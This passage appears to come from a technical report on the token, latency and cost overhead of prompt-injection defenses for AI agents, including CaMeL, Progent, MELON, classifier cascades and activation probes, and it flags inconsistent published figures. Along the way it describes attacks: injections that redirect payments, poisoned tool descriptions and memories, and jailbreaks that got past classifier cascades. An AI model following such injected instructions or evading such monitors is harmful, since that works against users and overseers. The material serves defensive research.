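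IsolateGPT also starts with a plan, written by a central model called the hub. Separate models, called spokes, carry out the steps, each with its own context. If a spoke tries to use another spoke's tools in a way the plan doesn't include, IsolateGPT raises an alert and asks the user. Ji and colleagues measured it on AgentDojo's benign tasks with GPT-4o. IsolateGPT used 4,358 tokens per task, compared with 8,020 for the undefended agent, because it took fewer turns and each spoke read only its own part of the work. But it took 13.4 seconds instead of 5.0, or 2.7 times as long.

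IsolateGPT also completed fewer tasks, 37% compared with 80% for the undefended agent. It therefore used 1.2 times as many tokens and 5.8 times as much time per completed task. Some of the token saving probably came from runs that ended before finishing the task.

### Tool-Guard: planning with part of the tool list

Tool-Guard defends against a related attack that puts instructions in a tool's description instead of a tool result. The planner reads these descriptions at every step, even for tools it never uses. Tool-Guard divides the tools into two lists and queries the planner separately with each one, so a description in one list can't affect the choice of a tool from the other (Shi, Wang and colleagues, *Think Twice Before You Act*, 2026).

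Tool-Guard starts with all tools on one list. After the planner proposes a tool call, one model call checks whether it fits the user's request, and another checks whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If either check fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a second list and plans the step again, up to two more times. A tool call takes four model calls if it passes on the first try and up to twelve if it doesn't.

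Shi and colleagues measured the overhead on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The token counts are totals for the benchmark, and the latencies are averages per task.

| Measure | Benign, no defense | Benign, Tool-Guard | Multiplier | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, Tool-Guard | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.84 million | 1.22 million | 1.5 | 1.61 million | 2.24 million | 1.4 |
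| Latency, Banking | 3.97 s | 14.77 s | 3.7 | 3.77 s | 12.92 s | 3.4 |
| Latency, Slack | 5.76 s | 25.03 s | 4.3 | 5.38 s | 27.47 s | 5.1 |
| Latency, Travel | 11.68 s | 40.48 s | 3.5 | 15.70 s | 50.50 s | 3.2 |
| Latency, Workspace | 6.02 s | 20.70 s | 3.4 | 5.59 s | 22.14 s | 4.0 |

The latency multipliers are close to what four calls in sequence would produce. The token multiplier is much lower, which suggests that tool descriptions make up a large part of each prompt. The two planner queries split these descriptions, so each one is read only once. The check against the user's request reads only that request and the earlier actions, and both checks return only true or false.

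An operator could probably avoid much of the delay by running the two planner queries in parallel, and then the two checks in parallel. The agent would then wait for two rounds of calls instead of four.

Shi and colleagues also tested a version that kept the checks but saved planner queries by dropping the split planning. With GPT-4o, it blocked attacks about as well, but the agent completed 56% of benign tasks instead of 72%, so the saved queries would not be worth the extra failed tasks.

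### Rules without a planner

Progent keeps the ordinary agent loop and adds only rules. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments. For example, a rule might let a payment tool send money only to accounts on a list. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the call against the rules and blocks it if it doesn't comply.

Rules that a person has written in advance add almost no overhead to a run, because the agent makes no extra model calls and its prompts don't change. The only notable overhead comes when a rule blocks a legitimate tool call and the agent has to find another way to do the task.

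The effort goes into writing the rules. An organization may have hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller warn that writing separate rules for each tool makes them inconsistent and hard to audit. They recommend shared modules for common rules, such as allowing files to be shared only within the company. The operator writes the rules once and then maintains them, and this work does not grow with the number of tasks the agent runs.

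A language model can instead write the rules for each request during the run. It has to read the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent reads any untrusted text. If this call reads 2,500 tokens and writes 300 in the example task, it adds $0.016, or 19% of the undefended price, and takes 6 seconds to write the rules. The call can overlap with the agent's first 2-second step, but the first tool call has to wait for the rules, so the user waits 4 seconds longer. An agent that handles many similar requests could reuse the rules.

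For Progent with model-written rules, Ji and colleagues measured 1.14 times the tokens and about 3.3 times the latency. Shi and colleagues measured 3.7 times the tokens and 1.2 times the latency.

Model-written rules can also be less complete than hand-written ones. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the model wrote a rule limiting which file the agent could read but not who could receive the money. An injection in the bill changed the recipient, and the payment passed the check. In Ji and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 2.7% of runs with the model-written rules and in none with the hand-written rules.

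## Why published overhead figures disagree

Measurements of CaMeL, a defense whose planner writes the whole plan as a program, range from 0.6 to more than ten times the undefended agent's token use. Figures for other defenses also vary widely. Some of this variation reflects real differences between tasks and models, but much of it comes from which tokens researchers count, which runs they include and how they average the results. At least one figure is probably a mistake.

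### Five studies side by side

The table covers five studies that each measured several defenses. Each cell gives the token multiplier, then the latency multiplier. A dash means the study gives no figure. Where a study lists input and output tokens separately, the table uses the input count.

| Study | Model and runs | Tokens counted | CaMeL | Task Shield | MELON | Tool Filter | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
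| Ji and colleagues | GPT-4o, benign | One total per task | 0.63 / 3.5 | 62.5 / 3.5 | 6.7 / 2.8 | 0.65 / 0.86 | 1.03 / 0.79 |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, mean | GPT-4o | Input without tool descriptions | 3.6 / – | – | – | 4.4 / – | – |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, median | GPT-4o | Input without tool descriptions | 1.8 / – | – | – | 7.1 / – | – |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacked | Input to the agent's model only | 10.6 / 14.4 | – | 0.94 / 1.4 | – | – |
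| He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, attacked | Input to the agent's model only | 3.9 / 7.4 | – | 1.8 / 2.1 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Input | – | 1.8 / 3.1 | 2.1 / 1.9 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 1.04 / 0.79 |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, benign | One total for all tasks | – | – | – | 0.58 / – | 3.7 / 1.2 |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, attacked | One total for all tasks | – | – | – | 0.52 / – | 3.6 / 1.6 |

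All the studies used AgentDojo except Wang and colleagues' study, which used its own benchmark, AgentPI. In the first row, Progent uses hand-written rules. Tool Filter has a model choose the tools a task needs and hides the rest from the agent. The attacks in the last row are in tool descriptions, not tool results.

Studies disagree widely on the overhead of even one of the simplest defenses, repeating the user's request after each tool result. It raised input tokens by 7% in tests by Wang and colleagues and by 56% in tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. Tests by He and colleagues found increases of 26% with Gemini and 79% with Llama. In benign runs by Shi and colleagues, the agent used 3.5 times as many total tokens with the defense as without it. Part of the variation may be real, but even a threefold difference between two studies of the same defense may come from their test setups.

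This comparison also casts doubt on Progent's token multiplier of 3.7. Shi and colleagues counted 0.84 million tokens for the undefended agent, 2.98 million with the repeated request and 3.07 million with Progent. Progent therefore used 3% more tokens than the repeated request, and the other two studies put its overhead at 3% to 4% over no defense. Something in the setup, such as a different agent program or counting method, may have inflated both counts, in which case Progent did not cause most of the increase.

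### Three sets of figures for CaMeL

CaMeL can use fewer tokens in total and still take longer, as in the example task with one retry. It uses fewer input tokens but more output tokens, which are slower to generate. Ji and colleagues report a single count of tokens per task, which doesn't separate input from output.

Average overhead figures can hide large differences between types of task. CaMeL took 2.1 times as long as the undefended agent on Workspace tasks and 5.2 times as long on Travel tasks. It used 0.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent on both.

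Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a slightly older version of GPT-4o on the same benchmark and got a token multiplier for CaMeL about six times as high as Ji and colleagues did. Counting input and output together, their CaMeL runs average about 15,300 tokens, three times the 5,083 that Ji and colleagues measured. Their undefended runs average about 4,070 tokens, half of Ji and colleagues' 8,020. Together, these two differences produce the sixfold gap.

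The baseline is probably smaller because Bhagwatkar and colleagues left out tool descriptions. The difference in CaMeL's own token use is harder to explain, but the two teams may have run it with different settings. Ji and colleagues switched off every part of a defense that requires manual configuration, which for CaMeL includes security labels. With its rules on, CaMeL can block more calls, and it uses more tokens if the planner then tries again.

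Overhead figures also depend on whether they are medians or means. In the tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, CaMeL's median input was 3,643 tokens and its mean was 13,463. Half the tasks used no more than the median, so the other half used at least 86% of all input tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, CaMeL would cost 2.0 times as much as no defense based on the medians and 4.3 times as much based on the means. The mean is the better figure for budgeting, because the bill is the sum of all runs. The median is a better guide to what a typical task uses.

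The same study's text gives CaMeL's median input multiplier as 2.82, but the numbers in its table give 1.82. The difference of exactly 1 could be a slip, but the output multiplier doesn't match either (2.73 in the text, 2.16 from the table). The paper by He and colleagues has a similar mismatch. Its introduction says CaMeL uses about five times as many tokens as the baseline, but its table shows 10.6 times as many input tokens on Gemini and 3.9 times as many on Llama. The table numbers are safer to use because readers can check the division.

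The gap between Gemini and Llama comes partly from the undefended agents. With CaMeL, Gemini used 126,572 input tokens per task, 1.4 times as many as Llama's 89,720. But without a defense, Llama used 22,770 and Gemini 11,924, so the baseline for calculating CaMeL's overhead is almost twice as large for Llama. Output differed more. With CaMeL, Gemini generated 22,727 tokens per task, 28 times its undefended amount, while Llama generated 3,242, 7 times its undefended amount. The study doesn't give a reason, but failed programs and long reasoning would both increase output.

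### Task Shield's 62

The multiplier of 62.5 for Task Shield is almost certainly a counting error. Ji and colleagues list these averages per task, in this order:

| Task suite | Tokens, no defense | Tokens, Task Shield | Time, Task Shield | Tokens if the baseline's counter never reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 9,534 | 172,879 | 28.2 s | 191,000 |
| Travel | 12,900 | 600,136 | 15.8 s | 510,000 |
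| Banking | 3,216 | 766,072 | 4.2 s | 665,000 |
| Slack | 4,149 | 830,977 | 7.6 s | 734,000 |

Task Shield's token count rises from each suite to the next, even though Banking and Slack tasks are the shortest. The last column gives token counts calculated on the assumption that a program ran the undefended agent through the suites in this order, never reset its token counter, and recorded the running total after each task. These counts are within 18% of the Task Shield figures.

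The reported token counts are also impossible given the reported times. GPT-4o accepts at most 128,000 tokens per call, so 766,072 tokens would take at least six calls even if each were full, but the average Banking task finished in 4.2 seconds.

The correct figure can't be recovered from the table. If the counter did keep running, Task Shield's total for the whole benchmark was only a little above the undefended agent's 778,000 tokens. That is too low for a defense that makes two extra model calls per tool call, so the counter may have missed some of those calls too. Wang and colleagues' measurement of 1.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens is much more plausible. The two studies also roughly agree on latency, at 3.5 and 3.1 times the baseline, and a token-counting error wouldn't affect the latency measurements.

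MELON's 6.7 in the same study is also suspicious, because MELON adds about one model call per step and should roughly double the tokens. It did so in the tests by Wang and colleagues and in the Llama runs by He and colleagues. On Slack tasks, Ji and colleagues measured 15 times the tokens but only 3.6 times the latency. A counter that never reset would not explain MELON's token counts, because they don't rise steadily from suite to suite.

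### Calls and text that the count leaves out

Some studies count tokens only for the agent's own model calls. He and colleagues do this, and note that many defenses also call helper models, whose work shows up only in the latency. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find injections and then deletes them, appears to cut Gemini's input tokens to 0.54 times the baseline while taking 1.8 times as long, because the token count leaves out its detection calls.

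The omission also affects AttriGuard, He and colleagues' own defense, because its rewriting passes run on a helper model. In the example task, counting only the agent's tokens would miss more than half of the added cost at Opus 5.5's prices. The omission matters much less with a cheap helper, such as the GPT-4.1-mini they used. Readers can judge how much it matters only if the study lists the helper's tokens separately.

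Tool descriptions can raise or lower a multiplier. An undefended agent reads them at every step, while CaMeL's planner reads them once per program. Suppose the agent in the example task also had Anthropic's browser tools, which add about 6,600 tokens to each request. With these descriptions counted, the undefended agent reads 52,000 input tokens and CaMeL without retries reads 16,000, a multiplier of 0.31. Without the descriptions, the figures are 19,000 and 9,400, a multiplier of 0.49. The effect is smaller for a replay check, because each replay reads the descriptions again.

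Leaving out tool descriptions should especially distort the results for Tool Filter, which saves tokens mainly by removing those descriptions. Tool Filter used 0.5 to 0.8 times the baseline's tokens in the other three studies, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured 4.4 times the baseline's mean input tokens, an increase of about 12,800 per task.

The counting rule Bhagwatkar and colleagues used explains why the saving disappeared, but not why token use rose by 12,800. Even if Tool Filter put the whole tool list into an ordinary message, where the rule would count it, the list would probably be too short to explain the increase. The undefended runs of Bhagwatkar and colleagues are about 4,000 tokens shorter than those of Ji and colleagues. If tool descriptions account for that difference, 4,000 tokens covers reading them at every step of a task, so reading them once more would add far less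 than 12,800. The 4.4 is therefore best treated as an unexplained outlier.

None of the five studies' token tables separates cached from uncached input, although caching can raise or lower a defense's price multiplier.

### Benign runs, attacked runs and parallel calls

An injection can lengthen runs with or without a defense, so a multiplier from attacked runs may be too high or too low for normal use. Bhagwatkar and colleagues timed CaMeL and their own Sanitizer, which rewrites each tool result, on AgentDojo's Banking and Slack tasks. CaMeL took 2.5 times as long as the Sanitizer in attacked runs, the comparison they emphasize, but only 1.2 times as long in benign runs (839 seconds in total, compared with 700).

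CaMeL's average time per task rose from 33 seconds without attacks to 65 under attack, while the Sanitizer's stayed at about 27. The 33-second average is uncertain, because a total of 839 seconds over the two suites' 37 tasks comes to about 23 seconds per task. Ji and colleagues measured about 11 seconds for CaMeL on the same suites.

Attacks can also make a defense's overhead look smaller by raising the undefended agent's token use. AttriGuard replays steps that end in a tool call, yet its input was only 1.07 times the undefended amount on Gemini, compared with 2.0 times on Llama. Both He and colleagues, for AttriGuard, and Zhang and colleagues, for AgentSentry, explain that the undefended agent spends tokens on the attacker's task. For benign runs, an operator should plan for input closer to 2.0 times the undefended amount, plus the helper model's tokens.

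Latency also depends on whether the defense's calls run at the same time as the agent's. In the example task, MELON's four masked runs each generate 100 tokens, which takes 2 seconds. Generation time rises from 10 seconds to 18 if each masked run waits for the agent's step to finish, but stays at about 10 seconds if they run in parallel.

The measurements suggest that MELON's two calls often ran in sequence. With Llama, He and colleagues measured 1.8 times the input tokens, 2.2 times the output tokens and 2.1 times the latency, roughly what two calls in a row would take. Running the calls in parallel might bring latency well below the published 2.1 times.

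### Defenses that look faster than no defense

In the Gemini tests by He and colleagues, an agent defended by PIGuard, a small classifier that scans tool results, took 0.58 times as long as an undefended one. Scanning can't speed up the agent's model, so the agent saved time by doing less of the task. PIGuard cut the share of benign tasks the agent completed from 57.6% to 34.8%, and from 33.2% to 11.0% in the attacked runs that He and colleagues timed.

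The token counts support this explanation. With PIGuard, Gemini processed 34% as many input tokens and generated 47% as many output tokens as the baseline. With Llama, input barely changed, but output and latency both fell to about 82% of the baseline.

Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for Progent, whose runs took 0.79 times as long as runs with no defense in their tests. They attribute the speedup to early refusal, in which the defense ends runs it judges suspicious, and found that the agent completed less than 30% of the benign tasks. But runs that end early should use fewer tokens, and Progent used 4% more input tokens and 11% more output tokens. The call that writes Progent's rules might account for the extra tokens, but it would also take time. Some of the apparent speedup may therefore come from variation in the provider's speed.

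Ji and colleagues also measured 0.79 for Progent, this time with hand-written rules. The agent still completed 72% of tasks, compared with 80% without a defense, so early refusal can explain less of the saving in that test.

Tool Filter is different because it can save real work. The agent reads a shorter tool list at every step, and Ji and colleagues also saw fewer steps per task. But the filter can remove a tool the agent needs, and the agent completed 70% of tasks with the filter on.

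### Cost per completed task

Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the share of tasks completed shows whether a defense saves work or just gives up sooner. If m is the usual multiplier, u₀ the share of tasks completed without the defense and u the share completed with it, then

multiplier per completed task = m · u₀ / u

In the attacked Gemini runs, the agent took 6.7 seconds per attempt with PIGuard and 11.5 seconds without a defense. But it completed only 11.0% of tasks with PIGuard, compared with 33.2% without a defense, so its time per completed task was about 1.75 times as long (60.5 seconds versus 34.6).

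The table shows the same calculation for other defenses in the Gemini runs by He and colleagues. The last two columns combine each defense's latency with its completion rate for the same attack.

| Defense | Time per attempt | Multiplier | Tasks completed | Time per completed task | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 s | 1.0 | 33.2% | 34.6 s | 1.0 |
| PIGuard | 6.7 s | 0.58 | 11.0% | 60.5 s | 1.75 |
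| Prompt Guard | 10.1 s | 0.88 | 25.4% | 39.7 s | 1.1 |
| MELON | 16.6 s | 1.4 | 22.0% | 75.2 s | 2.2 |
| PromptArmor | 21.1 s | 1.8 | 50.5% | 41.7 s | 1.2 |
| DataSentinel | 25.8 s | 2.2 | 27.4% | 94.1 s | 2.7 |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 s | 2.8 | 52.8% | 61.3 s | 1.8 |
| IPIGuard | 102.9 s | 9.0 | 59.6% | 172.6 s | 5.0 |
| CaMeL | 165.5 s | 14.4 | 42.2% | 392.3 s | 11.4 |

AttriGuard took almost five times as long as PIGuard per attempt but about the same time per completed task. Several slower defenses look better per completed task because they helped the agent finish the user's task despite the injection. That advantage would mostly disappear in benign runs. He and colleagues timed only attacked runs, so the time per completed benign task can't be calculated from this study.

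The Llama latencies vary less, from 0.83 times the baseline for PIGuard to 7.4 for CaMeL, with AttriGuard at 2.9 and IPIGuard at 3.6.

Ji and colleagues timed benign runs, which are closer to normal use. The next table gives their multipliers per attempt and per completed task, omitting Task Shield because its token count is unreliable.

| Defense | Tasks completed | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per completed task | Time per attempt | Time per completed task |
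|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tool Filter | 70.1% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Progent, hand-written rules | 72.2% | 1.03 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Progent, model-written rules | 77.3% | 1.14 | 1.19 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| MELON | 72.1% | 6.7 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| CaMeL | 59.8% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Tool Filter keeps most of its token saving but loses its time saving. On average, CaMeL still uses fewer tokens than no defense, but its saving falls from 37% to 15%. On Travel tasks, however, CaMeL completed 25% and the undefended agent 70%, so CaMeL used 1.6 times as many tokens per completed task and took 14.5 times as long.

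Progent with hand-written rules appears 12% faster than no defense, but the rules can't have made the model quicker. On Slack tasks, the agent completed 90% both with and without Progent, yet took 16% less time with it, so variation in the provider's speed is a likely cause. Failures can also distort the comparison if the agent fails mostly on long tasks or mostly on short ones. Comparing only tasks completed both with and without the defense would remove that distortion, but this requires results for each task, not averages.

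Cost per completed task can also be too low, because it is calculated as if another attempt might fix any failure. If a defense always blocks a certain kind of task, retrying will never complete it, and the user has to do the work by hand or switch the defense off.

### Measurements on older models

The five studies measured overhead only on models that OpenAI, Google and Meta released in 2024 and 2025.

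Newer models could change the multipliers a lot, partly because some of them always reason before they answer. In the example task, full rewriting multiplies the writing time by 7.4. If the agent also writes 500 tokens of reasoning per step, the multiplier falls to 2.1, or to 2.7 if the rewriting model also reasons for 500 tokens per call. Rewriting still adds at least as many seconds, but the multiplier is lower because the agent takes longer even without the defense.

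A more capable model might also write correct CaMeL programs more often, which would reduce retries, or finish a task in fewer steps, which would lower the baseline. Operators who want a figure for a current model will probably have to measure it, ideally on their own tasks.

### What an overhead report should state

A reader can compare overhead figures, or apply them to another agent, only if the report states:

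- the exact version of the agent's model and of every helper model
- how the researchers configured the defense, including its rules and its limit on retries
- tokens and seconds for benign and attacked runs separately, with the undefended figures next to them
- input, cached input and output tokens for every call, and whether the count includes tool descriptions
- the mean and the median, and how many times each task ran
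- which calls ran in parallel
- the share of tasks completed with and without the defense, and the cost per completed task

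## Combining layers without paying for all of them

Most published overhead figures cover one defense at a time, while operators often run several. An operator can estimate the combined overhead from that of each defense, then lower it by running the defenses with the most overhead less often, though this also weakens the protection.

### How layers add up

Layers follow the same rules as single calls: tokens always add up, while delays add up only for calls that run in sequence.

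The overheads of separate layers add. If two layers each raise the work in a run to 2.0 times the undefended amount, each adds one undefended run's worth of work, so together they raise it to 3.0 times, not 4.0.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues took measurements that can test these rules. They ran AgentDojo with the Minimizer, which trims the arguments of each tool call; with the Sanitizer, which rewrites each tool result; and with both. The table shows how much time each setup added to the undefended total. The sums come from unrounded times.

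| Model and runs | Minimizer | Sanitizer | Sum of the two | Both together | Both, relative to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, benign | 746 s | 1,186 s | 1,933 s | 1,874 s | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, attacked | 7,360 s | 14,893 s | 22,253 s | 19,489 s | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B, benign | 141 s | 915 s | 1,055 s | 1,349 s | 1.28 |
| Qwen3-32B, attacked | 172 s | 35,452 s | 35,624 s | 38,564 s | 1.08 |

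The Minimizer works before the tool runs and the Sanitizer works after it, so their delays should add. In GPT-4o's benign runs, the delay from using both was within 3% of the sum of their separate delays, and the runs took 4.7 times as long as with no defense. Multiplying their separate slowdowns, 2.5 and 3.3, would have predicted about 8 times as long.

In GPT-4o's attacked runs, the Sanitizer and Minimizer together added less time than the sum of what each added alone. The Sanitizer may have reduced the Minimizer's work, because an agent that never reads the injection doesn't propose the attacker's tool calls. With Qwen3-32B, the combination added more time than the sum. The Minimizer added 141 seconds to benign runs by itself and 434 seconds on top of the Sanitizer. The difference is about 3 seconds per task, which a few extra agent steps could explain, but the totals don't include step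 counts.

With GPT-4o, the Sanitizer alone cut the success rate of the benchmark's attacks to zero, so the combination stopped no more of them. The combination also lowered the share of benign tasks that GPT-4o completed from 74% to 58%. Per completed task, the agent took 6.6 times as long as with no defense, compared with 3.7 times for the Sanitizer alone. Qwen3-32B completed about as many tasks with both layers as with one.

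These results don't rule out a benefit from the Minimizer. Stronger attacks got past the Sanitizer in 30% of cases on the Slack tasks, and the Minimizer might have stopped some of them from leaking data, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues didn't test the combination against those attacks. To find out whether an extra layer is worth its delay, an operator has to test it with attacks that get past the existing layers.

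### What caching does to the total

Prompt caching doesn't discount output tokens, so it lowers the agent's own price much more than the price of a layer that mostly generates output. With caching, the multiplier for rewriting every result in the example task therefore rises from 1.95 to 3.0.

The exact discount makes little difference. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for cached input and nothing extra for writing to the cache, the undefended task would cost about $0.038 instead of $0.041, and the multiplier would be 3.2. Caching still lowers the cost of the defended run from about $0.17 to about $0.12, so an operator comparing budgets needs dollar figures as well as multipliers.

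A layer can also make the agent's own calls more expensive by rewriting a tool result that is already in the history, which breaks the cache. Rewriting the result before it enters the history avoids this. Suppose a check at step 4 of the example task finds an injection in the first tool result, and the program cleans that result and repeats the step. Only the first 2,100 tokens of the prompt still match the cache, so the provider has to process the other 2,600 again. The input for the repeated step costs about $0.013, compared with $0.001 if the whole prompt were still cached. With the rewriting call and the new output, the repair costs about $0.036, nearly as much as the whole undefended run with caching.

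Waiting for a user's approval can also cause a cache miss. Anthropic's cheapest cache writes expire after five minutes. If the user takes longer than that to approve the last tool call, the provider has to process all 5,600 tokens of the final prompt again. This adds about $0.023, more than half the price of the cached run, although the approval step itself uses no tokens.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap check reads everything and passes only suspicious text to a costly one. The average cost per text is

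c₁ + p · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the costly check and p is the share of texts that reach the costly check. The formula also gives the average delay if the costly check waits for the cheap one.

Suppose the larger Prompt Guard model scans each tool result in the example task and sends 5% of them to be rewritten. A rewrite costs about $0.020 and takes 16 seconds. On average, the four results then add $0.004 and about 4 seconds, compared with $0.082 and 64 seconds if all four were rewritten. About 81% of runs have no rewrite and wait less than a second for the scans, while the other 19% wait at least 16 seconds longer. In a run with 40 tool results, the chance of at least one rewrite is 87%.

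Several things raise p:

- A lower threshold on the cheap check catches more injections and flags more harmless text.
- Longer texts have more windows, and each window is another chance of a false alarm. At one false alarm per hundred windows, p is about 2% for an 800-token result and 5% for an average web page.
- Some harmless text looks like an attack, such as a security newsletter that quotes injections or an email that is mostly instructions.
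- Attackers can plant obvious decoys on many pages, which raises the operator's bill even if no injection ever works.

The choice of detector can matter more than any of these. In tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, a detector from ProtectAI cut the share of benign tasks that GPT-4o completed from 83% to 41%. It must have flagged something in roughly half of the tasks the agent would otherwise have finished, so a cascade built on it would start a compute-intensive check in about half of all benign runs. *LlamaFirewall* reports a loss of only about one completed task in 66 with the larger Prompt Guard model.

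A cascade misses more injections than its slow check would alone, because the slow check never runs on the injections that the fast check misses. Suppose the fast check misses 10% of injections, the slow check misses 5%, and the misses are independent. The cascade then misses 14.5%: the 10% that the fast check doesn't pass on, plus 5% of the remaining 90%. Running both checks on every text and blocking whatever either one flags would miss 0.5%.

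A cascade blocks fewer harmless texts than two layers that can each block text independently. If the lighter first check flags 5% of harmless texts and the heavier second check flags 1%, the cascade blocks about 0.05% of them, while the independent layers block about 6%. The designer of a cascade can therefore set the first check to flag far more text than would be acceptable if that check blocked text by itself.

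### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed figures for cascades in its Constitutional Classifiers, which protect Claude against jailbreaks that try to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not build them for prompt injection, so the figures show how much a cascade can save but not how many injections it would catch.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original system, in which one fine-tuned language model checks the user's input and another scores the answer token by token as Claude writes it. The two classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

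*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that design with three successors. The table gives compute overhead relative to the older design and the number of serious vulnerabilities that paid testers found per thousand attempts.

| System | Relative compute overhead | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 |
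| One classifier that reads input and output together | 150% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of a small and a larger classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 |

If the 100% corresponds to the original 23.7%, the newest system adds about 0.8% to the compute of the model it guards. This is only an estimate, because the two papers used different classifiers to guard different versions of Claude.

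Most of the savings follow from the formula. In the cascade of two classifiers, the small one uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Halving p would save only about 12%, so further savings had to come from reducing c₁.

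The cascade caused only part of the drop from 150% to 27.8%. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to a newer classifier model and a more efficient pipeline. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 2.3, and the difference may be due to rounding in the published inputs.

The small classifier in the cascade was set to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and testers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as with the single classifier. But the counts behind the table's last three rows are only two, five and one, so the difference between 0.0088 and 0.0051 could be chance. Expert testers outside the paid program also found jailbreaks that worked against the two-classifier cascade on all the target questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

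### Probes that reuse the agent's own computation

As a language model reads and writes text, each layer of its network produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer uses. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to produce a score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the weighted sum.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many, so c₁ in the cascade formula is close to zero for the probe. The probe in Anthropic's system passes about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so the average compute is about 0.055 · c₂, roughly an eighth of the 0.43 for the cascade of two classifiers. Cunningham and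 colleagues also report an eightfold reduction.

The probe was nearly as accurate as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on a set of recorded jailbreaks. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighboring tokens, because otherwise one odd token could get a whole answer flagged. The probe did best when it used every layer. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

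A probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two classifiers. Averaging a probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers, and used less compute. When the probe sends an exchange to the classifier, the production system combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Operators adding a layer for protection should therefore prefer one that works differently from those already running.

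A similar probe could in principle check tool results for injections, since the agent's model has to process them anyway. It would need training on injections, and it would score each result once, when the model first processes it. The company that runs the model would have to build the probe, because developers who use the model through an ordinary API don't get its activations.

### Repairing only what looks risky

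ExpGuard applies a cascade to an agent's long-term memory. Some agents summarize finished tasks into short lessons, called experiences, and read them in later tasks. An injection in an experience can influence the agent long after the original web page or email is gone.

When the agent retrieves an experience, ExpGuard uses a small neural network to score the risk that the experience will help an attack or make the current task fail. If the score is over a threshold, a language model repairs the text and the network scores it again. ExpGuard withholds the experience if several repairs don't bring the score below the threshold.

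Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, measured the added time and tokens per task.

| Defense | Added time | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.69 s | 0 |
| ExpGuard | 9.69 s | 1,598 |
| A-MemGuard | 13.24 s | 2,471 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as auditor, with rewriting | 24.34 s | 4,067 |

ExpGuard added about 60% less time and 60% fewer tokens than the auditor. The standard deviation of ExpGuard's added time was 8.44 seconds, nearly as large as the mean, probably because some tasks need no repair and others need several rounds. The auditor's added time had about the same standard deviation but a much higher mean.

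Attacks also succeeded less often with ExpGuard than with the auditor in all nine combinations of attack and benchmark. On a benchmark where attackers overwrote experiences directly, for example, they succeeded in 10.9% of runs with ExpGuard and 20.6% with the auditor. The small network spotted risky experiences more accurately than Opus 5.5 with a few examples in its prompt. It learned to do this from replays of earlier tasks, with and without a neutralized copy of the experience. Chen and colleagues leave the overhead of those replays out of the figures above.

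Tests of ExpGuard show how a badly set threshold undermines a cascade. When the threshold was zero, ExpGuard withheld every experience. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 11% to 13% of tasks. At 0.99, nearly everything passed, and attacks succeeded in 57% to 69% of runs. The agent completed the most tasks at thresholds between 0.076 and 0.093, where ExpGuard repairs anything with an estimated risk of more than about 8%. Attacks still succeeded in 13% to 19% of runs at those settings.

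### Checking only actions with side effects

CausalArmor, from researchers at Google and Seoul National University, runs its check only before actions with side effects, such as sending, writing, paying or deleting something. The operator decides which tools need the check, and other tools, such as search, run without it.

When the agent proposes a privileged action Y in a context C, CausalArmor measures how much each part X of the context contributed to the choice:

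Δ_X = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

P is the probability of the action, and |Y| is its length in tokens. If removing the user's request makes the action much less likely, the action probably serves the user. CausalArmor computes Δ_U for the user's request and Δ_S for each tool result, and flags every result for which

Δ_S > Δ_U − τ

With the margin τ at its default of 0, CausalArmor flags a tool result when it influenced the action more than the user's request did. A language model then rewrites only the flagged results, given the user's request and the proposed tool. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading those results and has the agent choose an action again. Attacks succeeded in 0.29% of tests, compared with 1.75% when the reasoning was not blanked out.

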